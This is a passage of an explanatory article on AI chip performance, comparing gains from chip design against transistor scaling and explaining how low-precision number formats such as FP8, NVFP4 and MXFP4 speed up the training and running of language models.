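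The article presents 2.9× as the best case, but it is a reasonable central estimate rather than a ceiling, because the figure depends heavily on the shares of running time. The 64% for computation comes from BERT on a hypothetical 3 nm successor to the H100, whereas the formula requires shares from the older chip. In the article's measurements on NVIDIA's 12 nm V100, BERT spent 72% of its time on computation and 25% on bandwidth, which gives 3.2×. A speech-recognition model that spent 80% of its time on computation gives about 4.5×.

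The assumption that memory bandwidth stays the same is a bigger issue for forecasting, because a new accelerator usually comes with faster memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the bandwidth of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs doubled about every 3.4 years, much more slowly than their 16-bit throughput. If bandwidth doubled along with the move to 3 nm, the formula would give 4.7× instead of 2.9×. Holding bandwidth fixed makes sense for isolating what the accelerator's own transistors contribute, but it would be a poor way to predict the next product.

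Kundu, Guo and colleagues (2024), from the Belgian chip research centre imec and the University of California, Los Angeles, found independent support for the idea that memory is the obstacle. In *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training*, they modelled the training of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,024 accelerators, at seven process nodes from 12 nm to 1 nm. Training time dropped steeply at first, then levelled off beyond 5 nm. An outdated division of the chip's resources can't explain the levelling-off, because an algorithm divided up the accelerator's area and power afresh for each node. Raising memory bandwidth from 1 to 1.9 trillion bytes per second helped considerably, but raising it further did not, because the network between machines had become the bottleneck. When tested against published training times for A100 clusters,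 the predictions were mostly within 10%.

### A 12 nm design against newer GPUs

*Defying Moore* holds the transistors at 12 nm and changes the chip's design. The researchers chose 12 nm partly because US export controls restrict China's access to 7 nm and newer processes.

The Galileo design is a grid of small tiles. Each tile has a simple processor core, a unit that does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and its own share of the on-chip memory. On a conventional chip, a core requests data and waits for it to arrive. In Galileo, a small programmable core in each tile can send data ahead to the tiles that will need it, because an AI model's data movements are known in advance. Galileo also omits the hardware for 64-bit arithmetic and the large register files that hold the working data of thousands of threads on a GPU.

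The researchers sized one version, G7, to compete with the 7 nm A100 and another, G5, to compete with the 5 nm H100. This H100 is a 350-watt version with a lower peak than the one described earlier.

| | G7 | A100 | G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
| Die area (mm²) | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Peak 16-bit throughput (trillion per second) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
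| Rated power (watts) | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| Off-chip memory (GB) | 16 | 40 | 32 | 80 |
| Inference speed | 2.5× the A100 | – | 1.4× the H100 | – |
| Training speed | 2.2× the A100 | – | 1.1× the H100 | – |

The speeds are averages across the MLPerf tasks. G7 and the A100 have nearly the same peak throughput, so G7's whole speed advantage comes from keeping its arithmetic units busier. A comparison of peaks, such as Dally's, would miss this kind of gain. G7 also needs less memory bandwidth and has two stacks of memory, while the A100 has five. G7's modeled energy efficiency was six to seven times the A100's.

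The advantage nearly disappears against the H100. To match the H100's peak, G5 would have needed a bigger die than a factory can print. G5 also lost on BERT training, where NVIDIA's software automatically converts much of the work to FP8, an 8-bit format that Galileo did not use. The article argues that FP8 is a design change that G5 could adopt too. This is fair, but it means the H100 comparison is partly between two designs, so it does not cleanly separate the effect of design from that of transistors.

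The more serious problem is that nobody built Galileo. The researchers recorded the operations that AI programs perform, estimated how long a simulated Galileo would take for each, and compared the totals with results from real GPUs. A real Galileo would need a compiler and libraries as good as NVIDIA's to approach its simulated speed, and the article calls software a significant hurdle for new chips.

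The tests also leave out much of what matters for today's language models. They cover only single chips, and BERT was the only language model tested. The article argues that larger models such as GPT-3 have a similar structure, but these run across many chips, where Kundu and colleagues found that the network can limit performance. Memory capacity is also a problem, since the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 takes up 26 GB in 16-bit numbers and wouldn't fit in G7's 16 GB.

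### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in workload. Mining Bitcoin hardly uses off-chip memory, so nearly all of its running time is computation. Such a workload would gain almost the full 14.5× from a move to 3 nm under the formula in *Defying Moore*, while a language model gains 2.9×. Better transistors can therefore account for most of the past gains in mining chips and still help a language model much less on an unchanged design.

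Fuchs and Wentzlaff's flat CSR lines may hide a lot of design work, particularly for tasks that depend on memory. If a manufacturer moved an old AI chip to 3 nm without redesigning it, its transistors would have 14.5 times the potential but a language model would run only 2.9 times as fast, so its CSR would be 0.2. Keeping the CSR at 1 would take faster memory or a fivefold improvement in how the chip used its transistors.

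Galileo's CSR can be estimated too. By the article's estimates of transistor density, G7 would have about a quarter as many transistors as the A100, and its clock is 1.7 times as fast. Since it runs inference at 2.5 times the A100's speed, its CSR is about 6. The same calculation for G5 against the H100 gives about 4. These rough figures ignore power limits, but they are close to the sixfold CSR that Fuchs and Wentzlaff found for neural networks on FPGAs, which suggests that the two studies disagree less about AI than about other applications.

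The baselines differ too. Fuchs and Wentzlaff mostly compared specialised chips with earlier specialised chips, which leaves out the large initial gain from specialising. Galileo's baseline is a GPU that still includes hardware for other customers. Removing that hardware gives a one-time gain, which NVIDIA has started to get by cutting back 64-bit arithmetic in the B300.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff wrote for SIGARCH that returns from design tend to level off when a task has few possible implementations, when its speed comes mainly from parallelism, or when engineers have studied it for decades. They noted that returns in deep learning were still improving but expected these to level off too. *Defying Moore* criticises their paper for lacking a concrete treatment of deep learning.

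Some evidence suggests that AI chip designers had not run out of good ideas by 2024. In *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, Sankaralingam (2026) points out that a language model is limited by computation when it reads the user's prompt and by memory when it writes the answer. Using different hardware for each phase could raise throughput 1.8- to 2.5-fold, yet the major chip companies kept selling a single design for both. Sankaralingam works at NVIDIA and is arguing for automated chip design, so he has a reason to select examples of what human designers missed. Even so, a gain of that size would not have gone unused for years if the good ideas had already run out.

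### Growing chips instead of improving them

Wentzlaff returned to the question in *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (Yu and Wentzlaff, 2026), which modelled accelerators over the next eight process nodes, from 3 nm to A1.8 (0.18 nm). Yu and Wentzlaff found that because transistors are shrinking more slowly, keeping performance rising as it has in the past with current design approaches would require chips with at least 78 times the area. Their manufacturing cost would grow at least 117-fold.

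If the increase is spread evenly over eight nodes, area grows by a factor of about 1.7 and cost by about 1.8 at each step. A chip that started at the size of an H100 would end up covering more than 90% of a standard 300 mm wafer.

Stacking layers of silicon would add area without enlarging the chip's footprint, but it would also concentrate the heat. Yu and Wentzlaff found that liquid cooling could keep all of the transistors switched on for a limited number of layers. For chips that combine many accelerators, they suggest making each block slightly more general, so that it can do several jobs and the chip needs fewer blocks. They also expect customers to keep chips for longer, which is another reason to make them adaptable. This conflicts with the approach behind Galileo, which gained much of its efficiency by removing generality.

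The alternative to bigger chips is better design. Transistor density rose about 1.7-fold from 7 nm to 5 nm and less than 1.5-fold from 5 nm to 3 nm. Sankaralingam argues that designers must now double performance in each generation with essentially the same number of transistors. In Fuchs and Wentzlaff's terms, this requires a chip specialization return (CSR) of about 2 every generation, whereas GPUs running games achieved at most 1.6 over the whole period from 65 nm to 16 nm.

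## How do shorter number formats make a chip faster?

Shortening numbers is a direct way to get more arithmetic out of the same transistors. Halving a number's length halves the memory and wires it needs, and can shrink the circuit that multiplies it to about a quarter of the size. This difference in savings explains why Dally could credit the move from 32 bits to 8 with a factor of 16, even though each halving on recent chips has usually only doubled peak throughput.

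### Sign, exponent and significand

Most AI arithmetic uses floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. The number −5.2 × 10⁻⁴ consists of a sign, some digits and a power of ten. A floating-point number likewise has a sign, a significand that holds the digits, and an exponent that gives a power of two. Its value is

(−1)^*s* × 1.*f* × 2^(*e* − bias)

where *s* is the sign bit, *f* is the string of fraction bits, *e* is the exponent field read as a whole number, and the bias is a constant that makes negative powers possible. The digits always start with a 1, so the chip doesn't store it, and the significand is one bit longer than the stored fraction. The exception is when *e* is 0. The leading digit is then 0 and the power is 1 − bias, which gives the format a zero and a few very small values.

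FP4 has one sign bit, two exponent bits, one fraction bit and an exponent bias of 1. If the exponent field *e* is 2 and the fraction bit *f* is 1, the significand is 1.1 in binary, or 1.5, and the value is 1.5 × 2^(2−1) = 3. The possible values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, along with their negatives. The gaps widen as the numbers get larger in magnitude, whereas integer formats such as INT8 have no exponent and space their values evenly.

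Exponent bits determine a format's range and fraction bits determine its precision, so designers can trade one for the other. Google's BF16 has 16 bits, like FP16, but three more of them are for the exponent and three fewer for the fraction, which gives it about the same range as FP32. A name such as E4M3 means that the format has four exponent bits and three fraction bits. The M stands for mantissa, another word for the fraction.

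| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Significand length | Length squared | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | 24 | 576 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| TF32 | 19 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 121 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 121 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 64 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 57,344 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 448 |
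| INT8 | 8 | 0 | – | 8, with sign | 64 | 127 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

### Why multipliers shrink faster than the numbers

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a chip compares their signs, adds their exponents and multiplies their significands. The last step works like long multiplication, in which every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. Multiplying two *n*-bit significands therefore takes *n*² one-bit products, which the circuit adds up. That is 576 products for FP32, 121 for FP16, 16 for FP8 (E4M3) and 4 for FP4.

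Real multipliers follow this rule fairly closely. Wang and Kanwar (2019) report in *BFloat16* that a BF16 multiplier takes up about half the silicon of an FP16 one and an eighth of an FP32 one, while the squares of the significand widths predict factors of 1.9 and 9. Even a single bit can make a large difference. *The AetherFloat Family* (2026) proposes an 8-bit format with a 3-bit significand instead of FP8's 4. Its circuit for multiplying and adding is 33% smaller, though the circuit also differs in other ways.

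Dally's slides list the energy and area of individual operations. The energy figures come from a 2014 talk by the engineer Mark Horowitz, and the areas come from circuits laid out by design software for a 45 nm process. Newer transistors use much less energy, so the ratios between operations are more informative than the absolute values.

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Area (square micrometres) |
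|---|---|---|
| Multiply, 8-bit integer | 0.2 | 282 |
| Multiply, 32-bit integer | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| Multiply, FP16 | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| Multiply, FP32 | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| Add, 8-bit integer | 0.03 | 36 |
| Add, 32-bit integer | 0.1 | 137 |
| Add, FP16 | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| Add, FP32 | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| Read 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 | – |
| Read 32 bits from off-chip memory | 640 | – |

An FP32 multiplier is 4.7 times as large as an FP16 one, almost exactly the ratio of the squares of their significand lengths (24 and 11 bits). Going from 32-bit to 8-bit integers cuts the energy of a multiplication by a factor of 15.5. It cuts the energy of an addition only by a factor of three to four, because an adder handles each digit once, so its size grows in proportion to the number of digits.

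Dally's factor of 16 is therefore a good description of the energy spent on arithmetic. The K20X multiplied and added in FP32, which costs 4.6 picojoules by these figures. An 8-bit multiplication followed by a 32-bit integer addition costs 0.3, about 15 times less. (The addition stays at 32 bits because a running total of many products soon outgrows 8 bits.)

### Why a halving usually gives only a factor of two

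Moving numbers to the multiplier also takes energy, which falls only in proportion to their length. Suppose a chip reads both inputs from a small on-chip memory for every multiplication. A 32-bit read can deliver four 8-bit numbers, so switching from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers cuts the total energy for reading and arithmetic from 14.6 picojoules to 2.8, a factor of about 5. If both inputs come from off-chip memory, the arithmetic adds very little to the total and the factor is 4, or 2 for each halving of length. Chips save much of the energy spent on reading by using each number many times after reading it, but they can't save all of it.

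Peak throughput also rises as number formats get shorter. Dally (2022), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, lists the A100's peaks without sparsity as 156 trillion operations per second for TF32, 312 for FP16, 624 for INT8 and 1,248 for 4-bit integers. TF32 and FP16 both have 11-bit significands, so they need equally large multipliers, yet FP16 is twice as fast. They differ in data traffic, since the chip keeps each TF32 number in a 32-bit slot, twice the size of an FP16 number.

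*The Missing 2x*, a blog post by michalpitr, shows how this works inside a unit that multiplies BF16 numbers. The unit already has an 8-by-8-bit multiplier for the significands, which INT8 numbers can also use. Google's TPUs up to v4 reused the multiplier in roughly this way, so they ran INT8 no faster than BF16. But an INT8 number fills only half of the 16 input wires. Newer chips send two at once, which takes a second multiplier and an adder that can sum three numbers. In michalpitr's unoptimised circuits, this doubled INT8 throughput for a little over 20% more logic gates. Going beyond a factor of two would require more wires as well as more multipliers.

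Doubling arithmetic speed when numbers are half as long also keeps it matched to memory speed. To reach its peak, an H100 must perform about 590 operations for every 16-bit number it reads from off-chip memory. In 8-bit mode it performs twice as many operations per second but also reads twice as many numbers per second, so it still needs about 590 operations per number. If arithmetic speed quadrupled instead, software would have to use each number twice as often to keep the chip busy.

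Floating-point addition also limits the gains from shorter formats, because shrinking the multiplier further does little to shrink the circuits around it. To add two floating-point numbers, a chip has to shift one significand so that the digits line up, and it may have to shift the result afterwards. In michalpitr's BF16 unit, the two shifters took about 760 gates and the multiplier about 680. *LLM-FP4* (2023) reports a similar pattern, with multipliers taking up most of the area in integer units and adders most of the area in floating-point units.

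This is why an FP8 unit can need more area and power than an INT8 unit, even though its multiplier computes a quarter as many one-bit products. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) estimates the increase at 53% for an FP8 unit with four exponent bits, or 183% if the unit keeps its running total in FP32. Some designers are now using fewer bits for the running total. *MIAO* (2026) reports that, in a simulated 8-bit design, cutting the total's fraction from 7 bits to 5 saved 12.7% of the area and 13.9% of the energy, while cutting its exponent from 8 bits to 5 saved only 2.6% and 0.9%.

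Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, modelled complete matrix units, including the adders. At equal throughput, a 4-bit floating-point unit needed 54% of the area and 55% of the energy of an 8-bit one. Both figures would be 25% if area and energy scaled with the square of the number's length. The same silicon area can therefore deliver slightly less than twice the throughput. For chips that support both lengths, they set 4-bit throughput at twice the 8-bit rate to match the rate at which data can arrive.

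The factor of 16 applies to the energy of isolated arithmetic. The factor of 2 per halving applies to a whole chip, so it is the better guide for forecasting throughput.

### The B300 exception

NVIDIA's B300 departs from the usual ratio of FP4 to FP8 speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues give its peak as 14,000 trillion operations per second in FP4 and 4,500 trillion in FP8, a ratio of 3.1. NVIDIA lists an FP4 peak of up to 15,000 trillion for Blackwell Ultra, the GPU family that includes the B300, and says this is three times the FP8 rate.

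Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* reports that the B300's tensor cores deliver up to 50% more FP4 throughput than the B200's. Both chips use the same manufacturing process and two dies of the maximum size, so the gain did not come from better transistors. However, INT8 throughput fell from 4,500 trillion operations per second to 300 trillion, on top of the cuts to 64-bit arithmetic, and rated power rose by 200 watts. NVIDIA can make each of these throughput cuts only once.

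The extra throughput is also harder to use. Running 3.1 times as many operations on numbers half as long requires about 1.55 times as much data per second, unless the software uses each number more often. Work limited by memory bandwidth will therefore benefit little.

### Sharing a scale across a block

FP4's largest value is only 12 times its smallest nonzero one, but the numbers in an AI model vary far more. To deal with this, software can divide the numbers by a scale before rounding them and multiply by it afterwards. With 8-bit formats, one scale for a whole matrix can be enough. Shorter formats need a separate scale for each small block of numbers, as Darvish Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues explain in *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023). The paper evaluates the MX formats, an open standard backed by companies including Microsoft, AMD and NVIDIA.

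In MXFP4, each block has 32 FP4 values and one 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. NVIDIA's alternative, NVFP4, has blocks of 16 and an FP8 (E4M3) scale, which can take values between the powers of two. It adds one FP32 scale for the whole matrix. *MXCode* (2026) gives the storage cost as

bits per value = element bits + scale bits / block size

MXFP4 uses an average of 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per value, and NVFP4 uses 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits. The matrix-wide scale adds almost nothing to the average because so many values share it.

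Scaling costs little in arithmetic because the chip can leave the scales out until the end. If one block has scale *X* and values *P*ᵢ, and the other has scale *Y* and values *Q*ᵢ, then

Σ (*XP*ᵢ)(*YQ*ᵢ) = *XY* × Σ *P*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ

The chip performs 16 or 32 tiny multiplications, adds up the results and applies the scales once. A 5 nm test chip from NVIDIA used a related method with 4-bit integers. Dally reported that its scaling hardware added 0.8% to energy use when half of the inputs were zero.

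### A worked example

A block might hold the four numbers 0.9, −0.31, 0.07 and 2.4. The largest FP4 value is 6, so a scale of 2.4/6 = 0.4 makes the largest number in the block fit exactly.

| Original | Divided by 0.4 | Nearest FP4 value | Multiplied by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.25 | 2 | 0.8 |
| −0.31 | −0.775 | −1 | −0.4 |
| 0.07 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.4 | 6 | 6 | 2.4 |

The 0.07 becomes 0 because, after division by the scale, it is closer to 0 than to 0.5, the smallest positive value in FP4. The scale is large for the whole block because the block contains 2.4. If the other three numbers had their own block, the scale would be 0.9/6 = 0.15 and they would come back as 0.9, −0.3 and 0.075.

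Smaller blocks help because fewer numbers share a scale with an unusually large one. Chen and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, and divided the largest magnitude in each group by the group's root mean square, a measure of typical size. The median ratio was 6.2 when a whole row or column of a matrix shared a scale, 2.48 for blocks of 32 and 2.16 for blocks of 16.

The kind of scale matters too. MXFP4 would have to use 0.5 instead of 0.4, since 0.5 is the nearest power of two that keeps 2.4 within range. The 2.4 then becomes 4.8 and rounds to 4, so it comes back as 2.0. The four recovered numbers are 1.0, −0.25, 0 and 2.0, and the largest one is now off by 17%. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) points out that a power-of-two scale can leave up to one doubling of a format's range unused. FP8 (E4M3) spans about 18 doublings and can spare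 one, but FP4 spans fewer than four. NVFP4 avoids most of this waste in return for a quarter of a bit more storage per value. (Its scale would not be exactly 0.4 either, since the scale itself has to be rounded to FP8.)

### Savings in memory

NVFP4 uses about 3.5 times less memory than FP16 and 1.8 times less than FP8, according to NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference*. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model would shrink from 26 GB in 16-bit numbers to 7.3 GB in NVFP4.

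A language model that writes one answer at a time must read nearly all its parameters from memory for each new word or part of a word. At the H100's memory bandwidth, that takes at least 7.8 milliseconds with 16-bit numbers and 2.2 milliseconds with NVFP4. The H100 has no FP4 multipliers, but it could still save this time by loading the short numbers and converting them to a longer format on the chip.

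Storing numbers in a shorter format can make a chip faster even when its multipliers stay the same. Google's TPUs already converted numbers to BF16 before multiplying them, even if the software stored them in FP32. Wang and Kanwar report that storing more of the numbers in BF16 as well made Google's reference models 4% to 47% faster, with an average of about 14%. Halving the length of the stored numbers could have doubled the speed only if the models had spent all their time moving those numbers.

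## How few bits can models be trained and run with?

A shorter number format is useful only if models still work well with it. Developers already run some of the largest models with 4-bit weights, and NVIDIA has trained a model with 550 billion parameters mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. The evidence for formats below 4 bits comes from much smaller models and is mainly about running them, not training them more cheaply.

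Running a trained model takes only a forward pass, in which the chip multiplies the model's weights (its learned numbers) by activations (numbers that represent the input). Training adds a backward pass, which calculates a gradient for each weight. The gradient gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Each linear layer needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two of the same size in the backward pass.

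### Why training needs more precision

Gradients vary widely in size, and small ones round to zero. In FP4, this happens to any number less than 1/24 the size of the largest in its block. If it keeps happening to a weight's gradient, the weight stops improving.

Stochastic rounding corrects this on average. The chip rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. A scaled gradient of 0.1, which lies between the FP4 values 0 and 0.5, becomes 0.5 one time in five and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.1. Each individual result is less accurate, though. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA's researchers found that stochastic rounding kept training stable when applied to gradients. When they applied it to weights or activations, the training of a 1.2-billion-parameter model diverged, meaning that the loss stopped falling and got worse.

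To stop one unusually large number, or outlier, from stretching its block's scale, a Hadamard transform spreads it across its neighbours before rounding. It replaces each number in a group of 16 with the sum of all 16, some with their signs flipped, divided by 4. An outlier of 16 then adds or subtracts 4 everywhere in the group. If *A* and *B* are the matrices to multiply and *H* is the matrix that performs the transform, then

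(*AH*)(*H*ᵀ*B*) = *AB*

so the transform cancels out and changes only the rounding errors. NVIDIA's researchers used it for the multiplication that produces the weight gradients. It made the small model worse when they used it in the forward pass, probably because it added more rounding error than it removed.

Errors also build up over a long training run. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* (November 2026) explains that random errors tend to cancel out across the many tokens in a batch, while a consistent bias can compound across layers and steps.

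Weights can also get stuck switching between two rounded values. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, give an example with a single weight θ, a loss of (θ − ¼)² and rounding to whole numbers. The best rounded weight is 0, with a loss of 1/16. But when θ rounds to 0, the gradient pushes it up until it rounds to 1, and then a gradient three times as strong pushes it back down. The rounded weight spends about three steps at 0 for every step at 1, so the average loss is 3/16 however long training continues.

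"4-bit training" usually means only that the inputs to most matrix multiplications have 4 bits. NVIDIA keeps the master copy of the weights in FP32, which is precise enough to record small updates, and makes a new 4-bit copy for each multiplication.

### Large models trained in 4 bits

In a 2025 paper, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter language model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, and compared it with the same model trained in the 8-bit format FP8. The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. The two models had similar test scores. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. On coding tests, the 4-bit model averaged 56.7% and the 8-bit model 59.5%, a difference the researchers thought might be noise.

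NVIDIA kept the linear layers in the first two and last eight of the model's 62 blocks in BF16, which was 16% of all the linear layers. The calculations inside attention, the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and the output layer also stayed in longer formats. Training diverged when every linear layer used FP4, and the last layers were the most sensitive. NVIDIA also gave each 16-by-16 block of weights a single scale, so that the weights rounded to the same values in the forward and backward passes. Removing any one of these measures, or the stochastic rounding or Hadamard transforms, made the loss worse.

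Several later experiments used mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks called experts. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest of these models, built by NVIDIA, which has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion per token. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compares several training recipes on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues at AMD, 2026) simulates MXFP4 on chips without FP4 hardware.

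| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens | Format | Excess loss | Layers in longer formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | just over 1.5% (vs FP8) | 16% of linear layers, attention, embeddings, output |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | under 1.2% (vs BF16) | last 15% of the network |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | under 0.81% (vs BF16) | last 15% of the network |
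| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | under 0.4% (vs BF16) | last 15% of the network, attention projections, embeddings and others |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 billion | about 2 billion | MXFP4 | 0.2% (vs BF16) | output layer, expert selection |

The figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra is the least direct, because NVIDIA did not train a second 550-billion-parameter model in BF16. Instead, it copied the model at three points in the run, trained each copy in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens, and measured how far the loss fell below the original's. This brief BF16 training may not undo all the effects of training on trillions of tokens in 4 bits. The main run also diverged at one point, but switching to BF16 did not prevent it, so the 4-bit format was probably not the cause.

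Agrusa and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after about 300 billion tokens when every layer used 4 bits, even with their best recipe. The ranking of recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and some of the weaker ones looked best at first, so research on number formats needs long training runs.

*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports an apparent exception, a model trained in NVFP4 for 4.5 trillion tokens without special treatment for its first or last layers. Its unusual architecture normalises its internal values, which may help. The rest of its training used BF16.

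MXFP4 seems harder to train with than NVFP4. When NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model in each format, MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1-8B needed 8–9% more tokens in MXFP4 than in the longer format. With all three multiplications in MXFP4, training failed to converge with stochastic rounding or a randomised Hadamard transform, but converged with a fixed Hadamard transform.

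Wang and colleagues reduced the extra steps from 20% to 5% by detecting weights that kept switching between values and resetting each to the value it currently rounded to. However, they measured the loss only every 768 steps, and the remaining 5% is about that many steps.

### What 4-bit training saves

Closing a 1% gap in the loss can take much more training. In NVIDIA's comparison of the two 4-bit formats, making up one percentage point took 36% more tokens. At the same rate, closing the 1.5% gap between NVFP4 and BF16 would take nearly 60% more tokens, and closing a 0.4% gap would take about 13% more. This is a rough extrapolation from one model, although it is close to Wang and colleagues' result of 5% more steps for a 0.2% gap.

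Switching to a longer format late in training also narrows the gap, and takes less computation. NVIDIA's researchers returned the 12-billion-parameter model's forward pass to BF16 for the last 18% of the run, which cut the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%. Only about 6% of the total computation then ran in BF16.

The measured training speed-ups are far smaller than the gains in peak throughput. *Dory1.0-4B* reports that NVFP4 made training about 20% faster than BF16, although NVIDIA's chips multiply FP4 numbers at four to six times the BF16 rate. Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling 2 Small on GB300 systems, which use B300 GPUs, with NVFP4 for the expert layers' forward pass and the 8-bit format MXFP8 for the backward pass. This made pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, 8% faster than using MXFP8 throughout.

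Since FP4 has three times the peak throughput of FP8 on these chips, speeding up the whole forward pass would make the multiplications at most 1.29 times as fast overall:

1 / (⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓) ≈ 1.29

The actual gain was smaller because only the expert layers used 4 bits and training involves much more than multiplication. Communication between GPUs became a bottleneck once the arithmetic was faster, so the company also had to use fewer bits for the numbers sent between them.

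Gains are larger in reinforcement learning, where a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that earn a high reward. Generating answers resembles running a finished model, and its speed depends heavily on memory traffic. Thinking Machines Lab reports a 20% speed-up there. In LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model earned nearly the same rewards in 8-bit and 4-bit formats as in BF16, and generated answers faster.

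### Fewer bits as fewer parameters

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to predict the best number of bits from small experiments. They started from a standard formula for a model's loss,

*L* = *AN*^(−α) + *BD*^(−β) + *E*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. They proposed that training with *P* bits has the same effect as removing parameters, and replaced *N* with

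*N*_eff = *N*(1 − e^(−*P*/γ))³

The constant γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The expression is cubed because the weights, the activations and the numbers stored for attention are all shortened, and shortening each one reduces the effective size by a similar factor. Kumar and colleagues fitted the formula to 465 training runs and checked it on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

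They also assumed that training compute is proportional to *N* × *D* × *P*. The compute needed to reach a given loss is then proportional to *P*/(1 − e^(−*P*/γ))³. The best precision is the *P* that minimizes this expression, and it does not depend on the amount of compute available. Kumar and colleagues estimated it at 7–8 bits and warned that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large. Setting γ to 4 reproduces both predictions and gives the following figures.

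| Bits | Effective parameters | Cost of reaching the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 65% | 0.73 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 6% | 1.94 |

By this formula, 4-bit training takes 28% more chip time than 8-bit training if halving the number of bits doubles the speed. But the B300 runs FP4 at three times its FP8 rate. At that ratio and at peak throughput, 4-bit training would take about 15% less chip time than 8-bit, so the best precision depends on the chip as well as the model.

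The best number of bits also depends on the method of rounding. Kumar and colleagues fitted their formula to integer formats and shortened numbers only in the forward pass. *QuEST* (2025) used a better method and found that 4 bits slightly outperformed 3 and consistently outperformed anything longer. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the formula's predictions were inaccurate at low precision, and replaced the single number of bits with separate terms for the exponent, the fraction and the block size. Later work has kept the idea that shorter numbers reduce a model's effective size, but has moved the estimated optimum from 7–8 bits to about 4.

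Kim and colleagues challenge the prediction that the best precision is the same for every budget. Their formula treats rounding in the backward pass as a loss of training tokens and adds two constants for errors that never go away, such as those from the oscillating weight:

*L* = (*A*(ρ_*N* *N*)^(−α) + *B*(ρ_*D* *D*)^(−β))^γ + ε_f + ε_b + *E*

Here ρ_*N* and ρ_*D* reduce the effective numbers of parameters and tokens, ε_f and ε_b are the lasting errors from the forward and backward passes, and γ is now just a fitted exponent. A larger budget shrinks the first term but not these errors, so the best precision rises with the budget. The formula predicted the loss of held-out training runs with up to 11 times less squared error than earlier formulas did, but the largest model Kim and colleagues trained had only 0.9 billion parameters.

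NVIDIA's results seem to suggest the opposite, since its 550-billion-parameter model had a smaller gap than its smaller models. This is weak evidence, though, because the gaps were measured differently. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model of training and finds that low precision need not keep the error above a fixed level if the model's width and training time grow together. It is still unclear whether lasting errors will make 4-bit training less attractive for the largest models.

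The experiments also suggest reasons for using 4 bits in either the forward or the backward pass alone. Kim and colleagues found that moving only the forward pass to the 4-bit NVFP4 format raised the loss by 0.94–1.22%, compared with 0.32–0.72% for the backward pass. Yet Thinking Machines Lab used 4 bits in the forward pass and 8 in the backward pass, partly to avoid bias in the gradients. A model trained with a 4-bit forward pass also needs no conversion before it runs in 4 bits.

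### Running finished models

The simplest way to store a model's weights in fewer bits is to train it in BF16 and round the weights afterwards. Kumar and colleagues found that rounding does more damage when a model has been trained on more tokens per parameter, perhaps because each weight then holds more information. Past some point, more training makes the rounded model worse. This matters because developers often train small models for a long time to get models that take little compute to run. Llama-3-8B, for example, was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

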